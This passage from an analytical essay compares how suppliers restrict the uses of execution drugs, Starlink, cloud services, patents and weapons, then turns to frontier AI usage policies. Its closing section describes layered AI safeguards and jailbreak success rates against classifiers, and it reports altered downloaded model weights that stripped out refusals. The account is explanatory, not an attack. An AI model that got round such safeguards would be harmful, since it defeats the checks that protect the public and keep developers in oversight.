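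The Pentagon also has more bargaining power than a foreign customer. It writes the specification for a new bomber and pays for much of the development. The manufacturer needs government permission to sell the aircraft abroad, so if it rejects the Pentagon's terms, it may have no other customer. A foreign buyer usually chooses from weapons another country has already designed, then depends on that country for spare parts and ammunition.

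Arms makers have leverage because the Pentagon often has only one supplier for a given weapon. They use it to protect repair work, which brings in money for decades. Banning the Pentagon from using a weapon in certain operations would earn them nothing and could lose them the next contract.

They would also find such a ban hard to enforce. The Pentagon could review Ukraine's strikes because Ukraine needed its help with targeting. A missile manufacturer normally has no role in choosing the US Army's targets and often lacks the clearance to learn what they are. To approve individual missions, the manufacturer would need secret intelligence and staff to assess it.

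Many people would object even if a company could do this, because voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a war, but neither has the same control over a company's board. Google's protesting employees disagreed, writing that "we cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties". Their argument is strongest when the law does not yet adequately cover a new weapon or when secrecy keeps Congress from overseeing its use. It supports a company's right to refuse work more clearly than a right to supervise a military operation after delivery.

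The Pentagon has less control over terms when it buys software that a company already sells to the public. Its rules require officials to accept the standard commercial licence unless it conflicts with federal law or fails to meet the government's needs. The company has usually written that licence without the military in mind. A defence contract can therefore end up limiting lawful operations, as the Pentagon discovered with Anthropic's AI models.

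## Suppliers that refused governments a lawful use: execution drugs, Starlink and Microsoft's cloud

Drug makers, a satellite company and a cloud provider have each barred a government from a use that the government considered lawful. Most of their customers wanted the same products for other purposes, so these companies had less to lose by refusing than a weapons maker would.

### Execution drugs

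Hospira was the only American maker of sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic that states used in lethal injections. It had told the states that it objected to this use, but it could not control who bought the drug or what they did with it. Hospira had planned to move production to Italy, where it feared liability if any of the drug was used in an execution. In January 2011 it stopped making thiopental, according to Scientific American's *Death-Row Drug Dilemma*. The drug had brought in less than 0.25% of Hospira's sales. Stopping production also ended Hospira's supply to hospitals.

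Several states switched to pentobarbital, a sedative from the Danish company Lundbeck, which tried to keep the drug available only for patients. In mid-2011 Lundbeck replaced its distributors with a single one, Cardinal Health, which shipped directly to health-care facilities. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Pharmaceutical company restricts access to drug used in U.S. executions* describes how Lundbeck reviewed each order before it shipped and refused prisons in states that were carrying out executions. To get around the privity rule, Lundbeck also made every facility sign a promise not to use the drug for executions or resell it for that purpose.

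Lundbeck admitted that it could not guarantee results, and states had already stocked up on the drug. When Lundbeck sold the drug to the American company Akorn that December, Akorn promised not to sell it for executions, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Lethal injection drug access could put executions on hold*.

By May 2016 more than 20 American and European companies had blocked sales of their drugs for executions. GBH's *Pfizer to stop selling drugs for use in lethal injections* (2016) reports that Pfizer, which had bought Hospira, then restricted seven drugs. It sold them only to selected wholesalers and direct buyers, who could not resell them to prisons for executions. Government buyers had to certify that the drugs were for patient care. The restrictions closed the last source approved by federal drug regulators, although WHYY's *Pfizer says it's blocking use of drugs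 for lethal injections* predicted little immediate effect.

These controls are easy to evade because an execution needs little of the drug. Nevada's 2018 protocol called for 500 milligrams of the sedative midazolam, or ten 50-milligram vials. Prisons also treat sick inmates, so a wholesaler has good reason to keep selling them medicines.

Arkansas took advantage of this, according to the wholesaler McKesson (2017). McKesson said the state's prison department had bought Pfizer's vecuronium bromide, which paralyses muscles, on the pretence that its medical facility needed it. When McKesson learned of the planned executions, the department agreed to return the drug, but it kept the drug even after McKesson paid a full refund. A county judge barred its use on 19 April 2017. The state's supreme court lifted her order the next day, and Arkansas executed a man that night, as the ABA Journal's *One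 Arkansas inmate executed after SCOTUS rejects his stay requests* recounts. The court dismissed the case a year later because the drug had expired.

In May 2018 Nevada's prison department ordered midazolam from Cardinal Health for the execution of Scott Dozier, who had given up his appeals. The manufacturer, Alvogen, did not learn that the state had its drug until a public-records suit forced Nevada to name its suppliers. Alvogen sued the day before the scheduled execution, and Judge Elizabeth Gonzalez barred the state from using the drug hours before the execution was due to begin.

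After a week-long hearing, Gonzalez found that Nevada had bought the drug in bad faith, knowing that Alvogen objected. The prison system's pharmacy director reacted to Alvogen's objections with "Oh shit", the Death Penalty Information Center reports. She then asked her boss whether to order more, because she expected to be cut off once the press found out. Gonzalez denied the makers of the other two drugs the same protection, because there was no evidence that they had sales controls with Cardinal Health when Nevada bought from it.

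Nevada argued that Alvogen had no such controls either. The *Petition to Dissolve Stay of Execution Under NRS 176.492* (2018), from the Nevada Attorney General's Office, notes that Alvogen and Cardinal Health signed their restriction on 28 May, almost three weeks after the state placed its first order. Before then, an Alvogen executive had only an "impression" that Cardinal Health was not supplying prisons.

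The petition's broader argument, which cited *Lexmark* and the 1907 medicine case, was that even a signed restriction would bind only Cardinal Health. Alvogen had a possible answer, because American sales law can let a seller undo a sale that the buyer obtained by fraud. This answer would not require every restriction to bind all later owners of the goods. But by Alvogen's own account, Nevada had deceived the distributor, Cardinal Health, so the right to undo the sale may have belonged to Cardinal Health.

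No higher court settled the question. Dozier killed himself in January 2019. That October, the Nevada Supreme Court's *Order Dismissing Appeals* (2019) set aside the injunction as moot, because the state had no execution scheduled and the midazolam would expire within months.

The German company Fresenius Kabi lost a similar suit against Nebraska in August 2018. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in *Fresenius Kabi USA, LLC v. State of Nebraska* (2018) that the harm to the company's business was too speculative to justify stopping an execution, which took place the next day.

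Manufacturers got more leverage from their drugs' expiry dates than from lawsuits, because a state that could not find a new seller eventually ran out of usable drugs. South Carolina, Utah and Indiana went more than a decade without executions for this reason and resumed in 2024, according to AFP's *Lethal injection, nitrogen, firing squads* (2026).

States also changed drugs and suppliers. Florida began using midazolam in 2013, and by July 2018 states had used it in about 33 executions. Texas bought pentobarbital from a compounding pharmacy, which mixes drugs to order and so did not depend on Lundbeck's distributor. The state kept its suppliers' names secret under a 2015 law, but a news report named one in 2018, according to the Texas Tribune's *Houston-based pharmacy is supplier of state's execution drugs* (2018).

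Thirteen states passed execution secrecy laws between 2011 and 2018, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Behind the Curtain*. South Carolina's officials had made more than 1,300 contacts in search of drugs, and their director said they found a supplier only after the state passed such a law (PBS's *After a 12-year pause, South Carolina secures drug to resume lethal injections*). Secrecy undermines a use limit because the manufacturer cannot tell which reseller to cut off.

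Other states changed the method. Alabama first used nitrogen gas in 2024, and three large gas companies then took steps to keep their cylinders out of executions (Death Penalty Focus, *Three major nitrogen gas manufacturers will not allow their products*). In October 2026 President Trump approved a firing squad for Nidal Hasan, a military prisoner. It would be the military's first since 1945 (Sarat, 2026, *Firing Squads and Botched Executions*). *Are Firing Squad Executions Seeing a Revival in the U.S.?* (Greene, 2026) reports that officials are considering other methods partly because of supply problems and failed injections. The most recent failure was in Tennessee in September 2026, when Christa Pike survived two doses of pentobarbital. Officials had not explained the cause by the next day, so the case is weak evidence about the effects of drug shortages.

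The manufacturers delayed some executions but did not end the practice. The United States carried out 43 executions in 2011, when Lundbeck imposed its controls, and 47 in 2025. Of the 2025 executions, 39 were by injection, five by nitrogen and three by firing squad.

### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX could restrict Starlink itself, without relying on wholesalers or courts, because the dishes connect to the internet through its satellites. The company can turn off service in a particular area or to a single dish.

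Ukraine asked for Starlink two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Its army soon used the service for ordinary communications, directing artillery and watching video from drones. In February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, told a conference in Washington that the company had never meant Starlink to be a weapon. She accepted its use for military communications but objected to offensive uses, such as controlling armed drones. She said SpaceX had taken steps to limit offensive uses but did not describe them. Days earlier, Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had written that the company was not allowing Starlink to be used for long-range drone strikes. Starlink's commercial terms stated that the service was not designed or intended for use in weapons. Ukraine regarded strikes on Russian forces as lawful self-defence. Mykhailo Podolyak, a presidential adviser,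 replied that companies had to choose between Ukraine's freedom and Russia's aggression.

Musk has confirmed that he refused one Ukrainian request for Starlink coverage, in September 2022. Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with explosive sea drones, and asked him to turn on coverage there. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Musk denied this, saying that the area had never had coverage. Isaacson corrected his account, explaining that the Ukrainians had mistakenly thought the service extended to Crimea.

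In July 2025 Reuters, citing people familiar with the order, reported that Musk had cut coverage in parts of the Kherson region during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in late September 2022. According to the report, troops lost their drone video and an attempt to encircle a Russian position stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters is right, Musk withdrew a service that soldiers were relying on in the middle of an operation, which is more serious than refusing to extend one.

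By the time Shotwell spoke, SpaceX had announced Starshield, a separate service for governments. The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine, but it did not publish the terms. Isaacson writes that the military worked out the conditions of use and that Starshield let the American government decide how to use the system. In September 2023, the US Space Force confirmed a Starshield contract worth up to $70 million. Musk said he wanted Starlink to remain civilian and the government to control Starshield. Bloomberg reported in December 2024 that a further contract would give about 3,000 terminals in Ukraine access to Starshield.

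These contracts gave the American government more of the power Musk had exercised alone. Ukraine still faced restrictions, because the government had its own limits on strikes inside Russia.

SpaceX had leverage because no other satellite network could have replaced Starlink at the front. Ukraine could more easily carry out attacks without the company's permission, since many long-range drones follow a programmed route and do not need a constant internet connection. Ukrainian sea drones struck Sevastopol in October 2022 and the Crimea bridge in July 2023, although the public record does not fully show which communications links they used.

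SpaceX has since restricted the use of Starlink with Ukraine's agreement. Russian forces had fitted smuggled Starlink terminals to attack drones, so in early 2026 SpaceX worked with Ukraine's defence ministry to remotely block terminals in the country that were not on an approved list.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft learned from journalists how an Israeli intelligence unit was using its cloud. In August 2025 The Guardian, working with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The unit had collected millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Leaked files showed that Microsoft's data centres in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data.

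Three months earlier, Microsoft had said it had found no evidence that the military was using its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines. Its privacy promises also restricted it from reading what they stored in Azure. For a second review, Microsoft and an outside law firm examined the company's own accounts, emails and internal documents. These records supported parts of the report, including that the Israeli defence ministry had used storage in the Netherlands and AI services.

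On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. He cited Microsoft's standard terms of service, which prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He also thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information Microsoft could not get. The Israeli military had said it worked with companies under legally supervised agreements. Microsoft did not ask a court to rule, and it continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel.

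Microsoft could stop the service immediately, whereas a drug company has to recover vials it has already sold. But Unit 8200 seems to have prepared for this. According to The Guardian's sources, it moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not confirm this. An unnamed Israeli official said Microsoft's decision would not damage the military's capabilities. The available evidence suggests that the surveillance moved to another supplier.

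Israel had tried to prevent refusals like this one. In 2021 it signed a large cloud contract, Nimbus, with Google and Amazon. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that the contract bars both companies from cutting off a government body, even one that breaks their usual terms of service.

### Should a company be able to refuse?

The main objection to such refusals is that they are undemocratic, which critics also said of Anthropic's in 2026. Nebraska's voters had reinstated the death penalty in 2016 with 61% of the vote, and the judge who ruled against Fresenius Kabi said that halting the execution would "frustrate the will of the people" (DW's *Execution can go ahead despite drugmaker's opposition* (2018)). Nevada's petition likewise argued that only the people and their representatives should abolish capital punishment. If every supplier of a necessary product refuses, companies can in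 practice end a policy that voters have chosen to keep.

Defenders of refusal reply that a law allowing the state to do something does not oblige anyone to help. A state may lawfully build a prison, but no builder has to bid for the work. Judge Gonzalez described the issue in Nevada as the company's "right to decide not to do business with someone, including the government". In its petition, Nevada accepted that manufacturers may be free to refuse to deal directly with the state, but objected to their controlling a drug after someone else had sold it.

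The democratic objection is also weaker when voters cannot see what the government is doing. Georgia treats information about its executions as a "state secret", according to KFF Health News' *States Try to Obscure Execution Details as Drugmakers Hinder Lethal Injection*. Supporters of such laws say they protect suppliers and medical staff, and Nevada argued that campaigners use suppliers' names to press them to stop selling. Even so, a state that hides how it carries out a policy has a weaker claim to be acting on the will of the people. The people whose calls Unit 8200 recorded also generally could not vote in Israel, so Israeli elections gave them little protection.

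The case for a seller's freedom to refuse is weakest when a government has no alternative and the seller withdraws during an operation. Ukrainian soldiers could not have replaced Starlink during a battle, and Ukraine's voters had no say over Musk. He later said he would have turned on coverage near Crimea if the American president had ordered it. That would have put an elected official in charge, though not one elected by Ukrainians. A government can protect itself by settling in advance who controls the service, as the Pentagon did with Starshield and Israel did with Nimbus. Ukraine needed Starlink within days of an invasion and had little chance to negotiate such terms.

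## Which features go with use restrictions

Ukraine's army had no substitute for Starlink, and SpaceX could switch the service off. A builder who dislikes a steel merchant's terms can go to another merchant, and no merchant can disable a beam after selling it. The cases between these extremes suggest eight features of a technology or its market that might go with use restrictions.

A supplier can write a use restriction in one sentence, as Douglas Crockford did for his JSON code. The claims below therefore cover both whether suppliers restrict use and whether users comply. Any of these claims could turn out to be wrong.

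1. People can tell the uses apart, and some uses are worth more than others. A vague limit that worked for years would count against this. The ban on "Evil" and India's promise of "peaceful purposes" did not work.
2. The supplier keeps a legal right or practical control after delivery. Germany's conduct counts against this, because it respected Switzerland's refusal over the Gepard ammunition although Switzerland could not have recovered the rounds.
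3. Buyers can copy the product, or it copies itself, so one buyer could supply all the others. This fails as a general rule. Ukraine could not copy American missiles, which came with strict limits, while open-source programs are easy to copy and have none.
4. There are few suppliers. A limit that survived although buyers could get the same thing without it would count against this. Lexmark's customers had that choice, and the company had to offer a discount to get them to accept the limit.
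5. The supplier knows its buyers, and they come back. Limits that held equally well among anonymous buyers would count against this. Drug makers had the most trouble when prisons bought through wholesalers and kept their sources secret.
6. Someone can observe the use. Widespread obedience to a limit on hidden uses would count against this, but it would be hard to document.
7. Misuse could do grave harm. Cars are a counterexample, since road crashes kill more than a million people a year and dealers sell cars without use limits.
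8. The buyer cannot dictate terms. A limit that a much stronger buyer accepted and obeyed would count against this. No traditional weapons maker is publicly known to have held the Pentagon to one.

### Three pairs of similar products

The clearest test would compare two products that differ in only one feature. Three of the cases come fairly close, but none includes such a pair.

AT&T controlled patents on both the vacuum-tube amplifier and the transistor, which do much the same job, and licensed both to manufacturers it knew. It divided amplifier licenses by field of use but, as far as the record shows, put no field limits on transistor licenses. A strong patent and known licensees are therefore not enough to produce a field-of-use restriction.

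One possible explanation is that the transistor's uses were harder to separate. Home radio and cinema sound were distinct businesses by the late 1920s, whereas nobody in 1952 could have listed all the transistor's future uses. In Schuett's model, unrestricted licences make more sense when boundaries are that expensive to draw. But Bell could define a field when it wanted to, since it waived royalties on transistors for hearing aids.

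By then, AT&T also wanted other companies to improve the transistor, and it was defending an antitrust suit that attacked its earlier division of electronics by field. The lawsuit is probably the best explanation, because new field limits would have given the government more evidence. But comparing one pair of products can't rule out the other explanations.

Comparing Lexmark's toner cartridges with Autodesk's drawing program tests whether it matters that a supplier keeps a right in its product after delivery. Customers paid once for either product, and each company later pursued a dealer in used goods who had signed no agreement with it. Autodesk won because the court held that it had only licensed its program, while Lexmark lost because it had sold its cartridges.

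That supports the claim, but programs are also far easier to copy than cartridges. The Autodesk dispute was more about resale than use, and the two cases involved different courts and statutes.

Software offers a cleaner comparison because the product stayed much the same while the market changed. Van Houweling (2008), in *The New Servitudes*, recounts that computer makers in the 1950s and early 1960s supplied basic software at no extra charge and did not usually try to control its use. Customers wrote many of their own programs and swapped them in user groups. Serious efforts to control copying and use began in the mid-1960s, when independent companies started selling the same program to many customers.

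At first a typical software product had a few hundred corporate customers, who paid thousands of dollars and could be expected to read a contract before signing it. Personal computers brought tens or hundreds of thousands of buyers, who paid a few hundred dollars at most. Companies could no longer collect signatures, so they put the terms on or inside the package and declared that opening it meant accepting them. Easy copying therefore led to restrictions only once suppliers depended on selling copies. The switch to package terms also suggests that suppliers can impose limits without knowing their buyers.

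The third pair is the ATACMS missile as used by Ukraine and by the United States. The United States restricted where Ukraine could fire it, but the manufacturer does not restrict the US Army. The missile and the possible harm are the same, so the buyer's bargaining power seems to explain the difference.

However, the supplier's position also differs, because the United States shared the risks of Ukraine's strikes and could monitor them, while a manufacturer normally does neither when the US Army fires its weapons.

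Israel and Ukraine were both foreign buyers, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of bargaining power from that of nationality. Israel could make cluster munitions itself, whereas Ukraine depended on its suppliers for long-range missiles and mostly accepted their terms. The limit on Israel was also vaguer, so dependence may not explain the whole difference in compliance.

### The cases side by side

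In the table, Y means yes, N means no and P means partly. "Control" is a legal right or technical means that applied to the actual user after delivery, and a "weak buyer" is one that could not dictate terms. The table leaves out CRISPR crops and exported AI chips because it is too early to say how well their limits work.

| Case | Separable uses | Control | Copyable | Few suppliers | Known buyers | Visible use | Grave harm | Weak buyer | Outcome |
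|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema amplifiers | Y | Y | N | Y | Y | Y | N | Y | Held |
| Transistors | P | Y | N | Y | Y | Y | N | Y | No known limit |
| Toner cartridges | Y | P | N | N | N | N | N | Y | Failed |
| Java | Y | Y | Y | P | Y | Y | N | Y | Google avoided it |
| "Good, not Evil" code | N | P | Y | N | N | N | N | P | Failed |
| Soybean seed | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | Y | Held |
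| Research mice | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | P | N | P | Eased for academics |
| Indian reactor | N | N | N | Y | Y | P | Y | P | Failed |
| Israel's cluster munitions | N | N | N | N | Y | Y | Y | P | Failed |
| Ukraine's missiles | Y | P | N | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Held |
| US Army's missiles | Y | N | N | Y | Y | N | Y | N | No known limit |
| Execution drugs | Y | N | N | P | N | P | P | P | Held in part |
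| Starlink in Ukraine | Y | Y | N | Y | Y | P | Y | Y | Held in part |
| Unit 8200's cloud storage | Y | Y | N | N | Y | N | Y | P | User apparently moved |
| Steel and hammers | P | N | N | N | N | N | N | N | No limit |

The limits on amplifiers, soybean seed and Ukraine's missiles were the three that held more or less completely. In each case, people could tell permitted uses from forbidden ones and see what the user was doing. The supplier also had few rivals, knew its buyers, could set the terms and kept at least some control. The three cases differ on copying and grave harm, so neither feature seems necessary for a limit to hold.

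Transistors fit the pattern worst, because they had almost the same features as amplifiers but no known use restriction. Java's restriction looked strong until Google wrote its own software for running Java programs, which shows how quickly a sole supplier can gain a competitor. The drug makers are the opposite kind of exception. They had no control over vials already in a prison's stockroom, yet some states went years without executions as their drugs expired. Microsoft could not see what Unit 8200 was storing, but journalists found out, so someone other than the supplier can discover how a technology is being used.

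This evidence is thin, because eight yes-or-no features can combine in 256 ways and the table has only 15 rows. The cases aren't a representative sample, since most were included because they ended in a lawsuit or a public quarrel. The table leaves out ordinary licences, which people may simply obey, although surveys suggest that field limits are common in them. Many entries are also matters of judgement, and knowing how a case ended can influence the doubtful ones. The table can refute a claim that limits always require a particular feature, but it can't show how much each feature matters.

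### Why courts resist limits that follow goods

None of the eight features explains why courts enforce servitudes, which are private restrictions that bind every later owner, on land but usually not on goods. In an example from Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, someone can own a time-share in a holiday home in Boca Raton but not in a Rolex or a refrigerator.

An 1858 English decision extended the rule for land to movable property, but by 1904 courts had turned against the idea. That year they refused to enforce minimum prices printed on packets of tobacco and on boxes of heel pads for shoes, even against retailers who knew about them. In the heel-pad case, as Van Houweling recounts, a judge said, "You cannot in that way make conditions run with goods."

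In his 1928 article *Equitable Servitudes on Chattels*, the American law professor Zechariah Chafee found that the English cases gave no adequate reason for treating goods differently from land, and he suggested that restrictions on goods could be useful to business, according to *The Availability of Post-Sale Contractual Restrictions in the Wake of Impression Products*. He mentioned one possible reason for the difference, without endorsing it, which was that land changes hands slowly, after someone has investigated the title, while people buy and sell goods quickly.

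By 1956 Chafee had become more cautious. After a New Hampshire court enforced an agreement about a jukebox against someone who was not a party to it, he warned that courts should hesitate before imposing new burdens on later owners of goods. When the dispute returned to the court in *Pratte v. Balatsos* (1957), Chief Justice Kenison wrote that Chafee had convincingly explored the earlier ruling's "baleful implications". Kenison followed the ruling only because it was now state law.

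The speed at which goods change hands matters because each sale may require a check for restrictions. Suppose a second-hand shop spends $1 checking each $20 drill. The check costs 5% of the price, while a $1,000 title search on a $400,000 house costs 0.25%. By this reasoning, restrictions should follow expensive goods that are seldom resold. Missiles fit, and so do toner cartridges, whose restrictions did not survive resale. Soybeans also fit, although they are cheap and trade in bulk, because Monsanto's patent did not stop Bowman from reselling the beans he had bought. He infringed it only when he grew new ones.

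Merrill and Smith's *Optimal Standardization in the Law of Property* (2000) places the problem within a wider principle, which is that people can put almost anything in a contract but courts recognise only a short list of property rights. In an 1893 Massachusetts case, a man had left land to his granddaughter "and her heirs on her father's side". The court said he could not create a new kind of inheritance and gave her the land outright. Condominiums spread in the United States only after states passed laws for them in the 1960s.

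Merrill and Smith's explanation is that unusual rights make extra work for outsiders. If a few sellers can attach private restrictions to drills, every buyer of a used drill has to check for them, even if the drill has none. The buyer and seller who agree on a restriction have no reason to consider that work.

Open-source software is good evidence for this theory because no court imposed the rule against field limits. Programmers adopted it themselves after experience combining code with many different terms. The theory also fits the amplifier licence, whose elaborate definition of an amateur burdened mainly manufacturers that had agreed to it. Merrill and Smith concede that their principle is probably weakest in intellectual property. Many of the private limits in the table rest on patents or copyrights, so the principle describes the default for ordinary goods better than it predicts the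 exceptions.

Glen Robinson, a law professor who defended servitudes on goods in 2004, thought courts worried too much about outsiders. By Van Houweling's account, he argued that clear notice deals with most of the information problem and that antitrust law can deal with harm to competition. Goods also wear out, so restrictions on them don't last for generations the way restrictions on land can.

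The court cases support Robinson on notice. The cinema supplier knew about the limit on its amplifiers, and Impression Products knew about the limit on Lexmark's cartridges. But businesses that deal in restricted goods are unusually well informed. Van Houweling quotes the Supreme Court's observation, in a 1917 case about record players, that "not one purchaser in many would read such a notice". Good notice of a bad term can also create work for users. Everyone who read the JSON licence knew that it banned using the software for evil, and careful users spent years replacing the code.

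Van Houweling sorts the objections into three groups. Buyers may overlook or misunderstand a restriction, it may become outdated, and it may harm people who never agreed to it. Her example of an outdated restriction is a printer that works only with new cartridges, which looks worse if recycling improves. Two of the cases are better examples. The University of California's ban on use by the South African police outlived apartheid, and by 2006 Israel's agreement on cluster munitions was 30 years old and badly out of date.

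She also distinguishes people who buy a product from people who need permission to make one. A manufacturer has to study its patent licence anyway, so an extra limit adds little work, whereas someone buying the finished product is thinking about the product rather than a licence. This fits the table well, since the limits on amplifiers and seed both applied to people who needed permission to make something.

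Her reading of the amplifier case has held up less well. She thought the 1938 result made sense because the buyer knew about the limit and planned to break it, so it could not claim confusion. But in 2017 the Supreme Court ruled for Impression Products, which had also known about the limits on the goods it bought, and made the buyer's knowledge irrelevant.

Klerman and Bechtold would charge suppliers for the trouble their restrictions cause, with one fee to register a restriction and another to renew it. They expect the fees to discourage restrictions that are outdated or worth little. With a fee of $5 per item, a company might still register a restriction on a $50,000 machine but would drop one that earned it $2 a cartridge. Jotwell's review of their article mentions the registries for ships and motor vehicles as models. The scheme would suit goods with serial numbers. It would do less about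 the cost of fighting a doubtful restriction in court, which could by itself deter buyers, according to the review.

These theories concern restrictions that private owners create. Export law also binds later holders of goods, but a company can look up one government's published rules more easily than the private terms of every seller whose goods it handles. D'Onfro also objects that if sellers could restrict goods indefinitely, control over their use would concentrate in a few hands, much as it did under feudalism. A government's export rules concentrate power too, but voters have some say over the people who write them.

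### Limits for profit and limits against harm

Limits imposed for profit depend on some uses being worth more than others, as with AT&T's amplifiers, and on there being few rivals who could undercut the higher price. Easy copying gives suppliers another reason to limit use, as with seed and software. Grave harm is irrelevant to limits imposed for profit, and in the table it is needed to explain only the cases of cluster munitions, the reactor, missiles, drugs, Starlink and cloud storage.

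A supplier that restricts a use for profit will often sell permission for it at a higher price. Phone makers that were not allowed to use the free desktop version of Java could pay Sun for the phone edition. A supplier that restricts a use to prevent harm does not sell permission at any price. The Broad Institute does not offer a more expensive licence for sterile seed, although its power to refuse comes from a patent, as Monsanto's power to restrict replanting did.

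Commercial limits can also tolerate more cheating than arms-control limits. In the earlier example, charging cinemas more than households earned the patent owner an extra $98,000 from 100 cinemas. If ten of them got amplifiers at the household price, the owner would still gain 90 × $980 = $88,200. Suppose instead that a government sells reactors to 20 countries, and each has an independent 5% chance of using one to make a bomb. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so a 5% rate of cheating that would leave the patent owner with most of the extra revenue could be disastrous for arms control.

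Suppliers that fear grave harm have a greater need than patent owners to know their buyers and keep some control after delivery. Copying gives a patent owner a reason to impose a limit, but it makes these suppliers' task harder, because a single buyer who breaks the terms can supply others.

Governments tend to restrict who can get a technology, rather than how it is used, when they can't monitor its use closely enough. They did this with milling machines for the Soviet bloc and now do it with rented AI chips. These restrictions also keep the technology from people who would have used it harmlessly.

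## Use limits on frontier AI: usage policies, model licences and technical safeguards

An AI company that runs its model on its own servers can watch how people use it more closely than most suppliers in the earlier cases could. It can also refuse one request and answer the same customer's next one. It loses much of that control when a customer runs the model inside a secure system, and nearly all of it when the company publishes the weights.

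### A forbidden request on the company's own servers

Anyone who opens an account with an AI company accepts its usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also applies to people without an account, such as a bank's customers using a help chat the bank built on Claude. A contract might not bind those customers, because they never dealt with Anthropic, but the technical safeguards apply to anyone who uses the chat.

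Companies arrange their safeguards differently, but a request for help making a nerve agent would typically go through several. First, a filter, usually a smaller AI model, checks the request for forbidden subjects. If the request gets past it, the main model will probably refuse, because its developers trained it on many examples of such requests paired with refusals. A second filter checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway.

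Other software looks for patterns across the whole account. Google automatically scans use of its Gemini models, and staff then look at projects that repeatedly raise suspicion, according to its *Abuse monitoring*. Anthropic may warn a customer or slow, suspend or close the account. OpenAI lets customers appeal.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, tested the filters against 10,000 machine-written attempts to get past the safeguards on subjects such as chemical weapons. The filters cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased the computing power needed by about 24%.

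Even small error rates can make most refusals mistaken when almost all requests are harmless. If 10 requests in a million were real attempts to make a weapon, filters with those error rates would stop nine or ten of them and also refuse about 3,800 innocent requests. This helps explain why Anthropic does not treat a blocked answer as proof that a customer broke the rules.

A filter cannot determine a user's purpose from the request alone. A question about a flaw in a hospital's software might come from the hospital's security team or from an extortionist. Anthropic therefore lets security professionals and life scientists apply for looser safeguards. The application resembles an exporter's end-use statement, except that Anthropic can continue to monitor use after approving it.

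AI companies know their business customers fairly well but know much less about their consumers. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign users from Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not immediately check who its users were, so it withdrew both models altogether, as Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports. The company then revised its terms to let it ask consumers, but not business customers, for identity documents.

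### Secure systems and downloaded weights

A government agency may want to run a model on computers that the developer cannot monitor, such as a classified network. The model keeps its trained refusals, which are stored in its weights, and the developer can install filters alongside it. But if the logs stay with the customer, the developer may never learn what users asked. The developer can withhold updates or end the contract, which takes longer than closing an account.

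In a statement defending its agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI criticised other AI labs for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. It said it had kept control of its safeguards, would run its models only through the cloud, and would have security-cleared employees involved. Elsewhere, OpenAI accepts that in highly sensitive settings its "visibility may appropriately be limited". Allison-Hope and Levine (2026) argue in *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of 'All Lawful Use'* that a company's responsibility goes beyond contract terms to restricting what its products can do.

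Once people can download a model's weights, its maker can no longer monitor or filter their use of it or suspend their access, and the refusals trained into the model last only until somebody alters it. Amazon released the weights of Ergo, a model for programming and agents, on 1 December 2026. Its licence forbids deliberately circumventing the safeguards. By the next day, copies altered in breach of this term were circulating on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as Cornelißen reports in *Amazon Ergo* (2026).

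Few people can run Ergo at home, though. The smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight current data-centre processors, depending on the type. Many users will therefore rent it from a hosting company, which can choose to install filters and close accounts as Anthropic does.

### What four companies forbid

The four policies below come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), which makes the chatbot Grok. Anthropic's current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026). OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) have been in force since 20 November, and SpaceXSI (2026) adopted its acceptable use policy in August. Google's policy is the *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

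| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No designing or operating weapons, including targeting | No developing, buying or using weapons, including conventional ones | No clause on weapons; bans help with violence and illegal goods | Names only biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons |
| Surveillance | No tracking people without consent; no predictive policing or battlefield management | No live biometric identification in public; no face databases without consent | No tracking or monitoring people without consent | No general clause; bans espionage, stalking and privacy violations |
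| Cyberattack | No attacks, and no hunting for flaws without the system owner's permission | No malicious or abusive cyber activity | No malware, phishing or disruption of services | No hacking or phishing |
| Political use | No deception, voter suppression or disguised automated messages | No campaigning or lobbying | No misleading claims about democratic processes made to deceive | No clause on campaigning; bans deceptive impersonation and forged endorsements |

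Even a short policy may forbid a good deal, because all four companies also ban illegal use. The policies differ in which legal uses they forbid. A licensed gunmaker who used the models to design a new rifle would break Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules but apparently not the weapons clause in SpaceXSI's policy.

The companies can also make exceptions. Anthropic may agree to different limits with a government customer if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Google can waive its rules where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. OpenAI may conditionally approve a forbidden use for a named partner, and any national security, intelligence or police work needs its approval.

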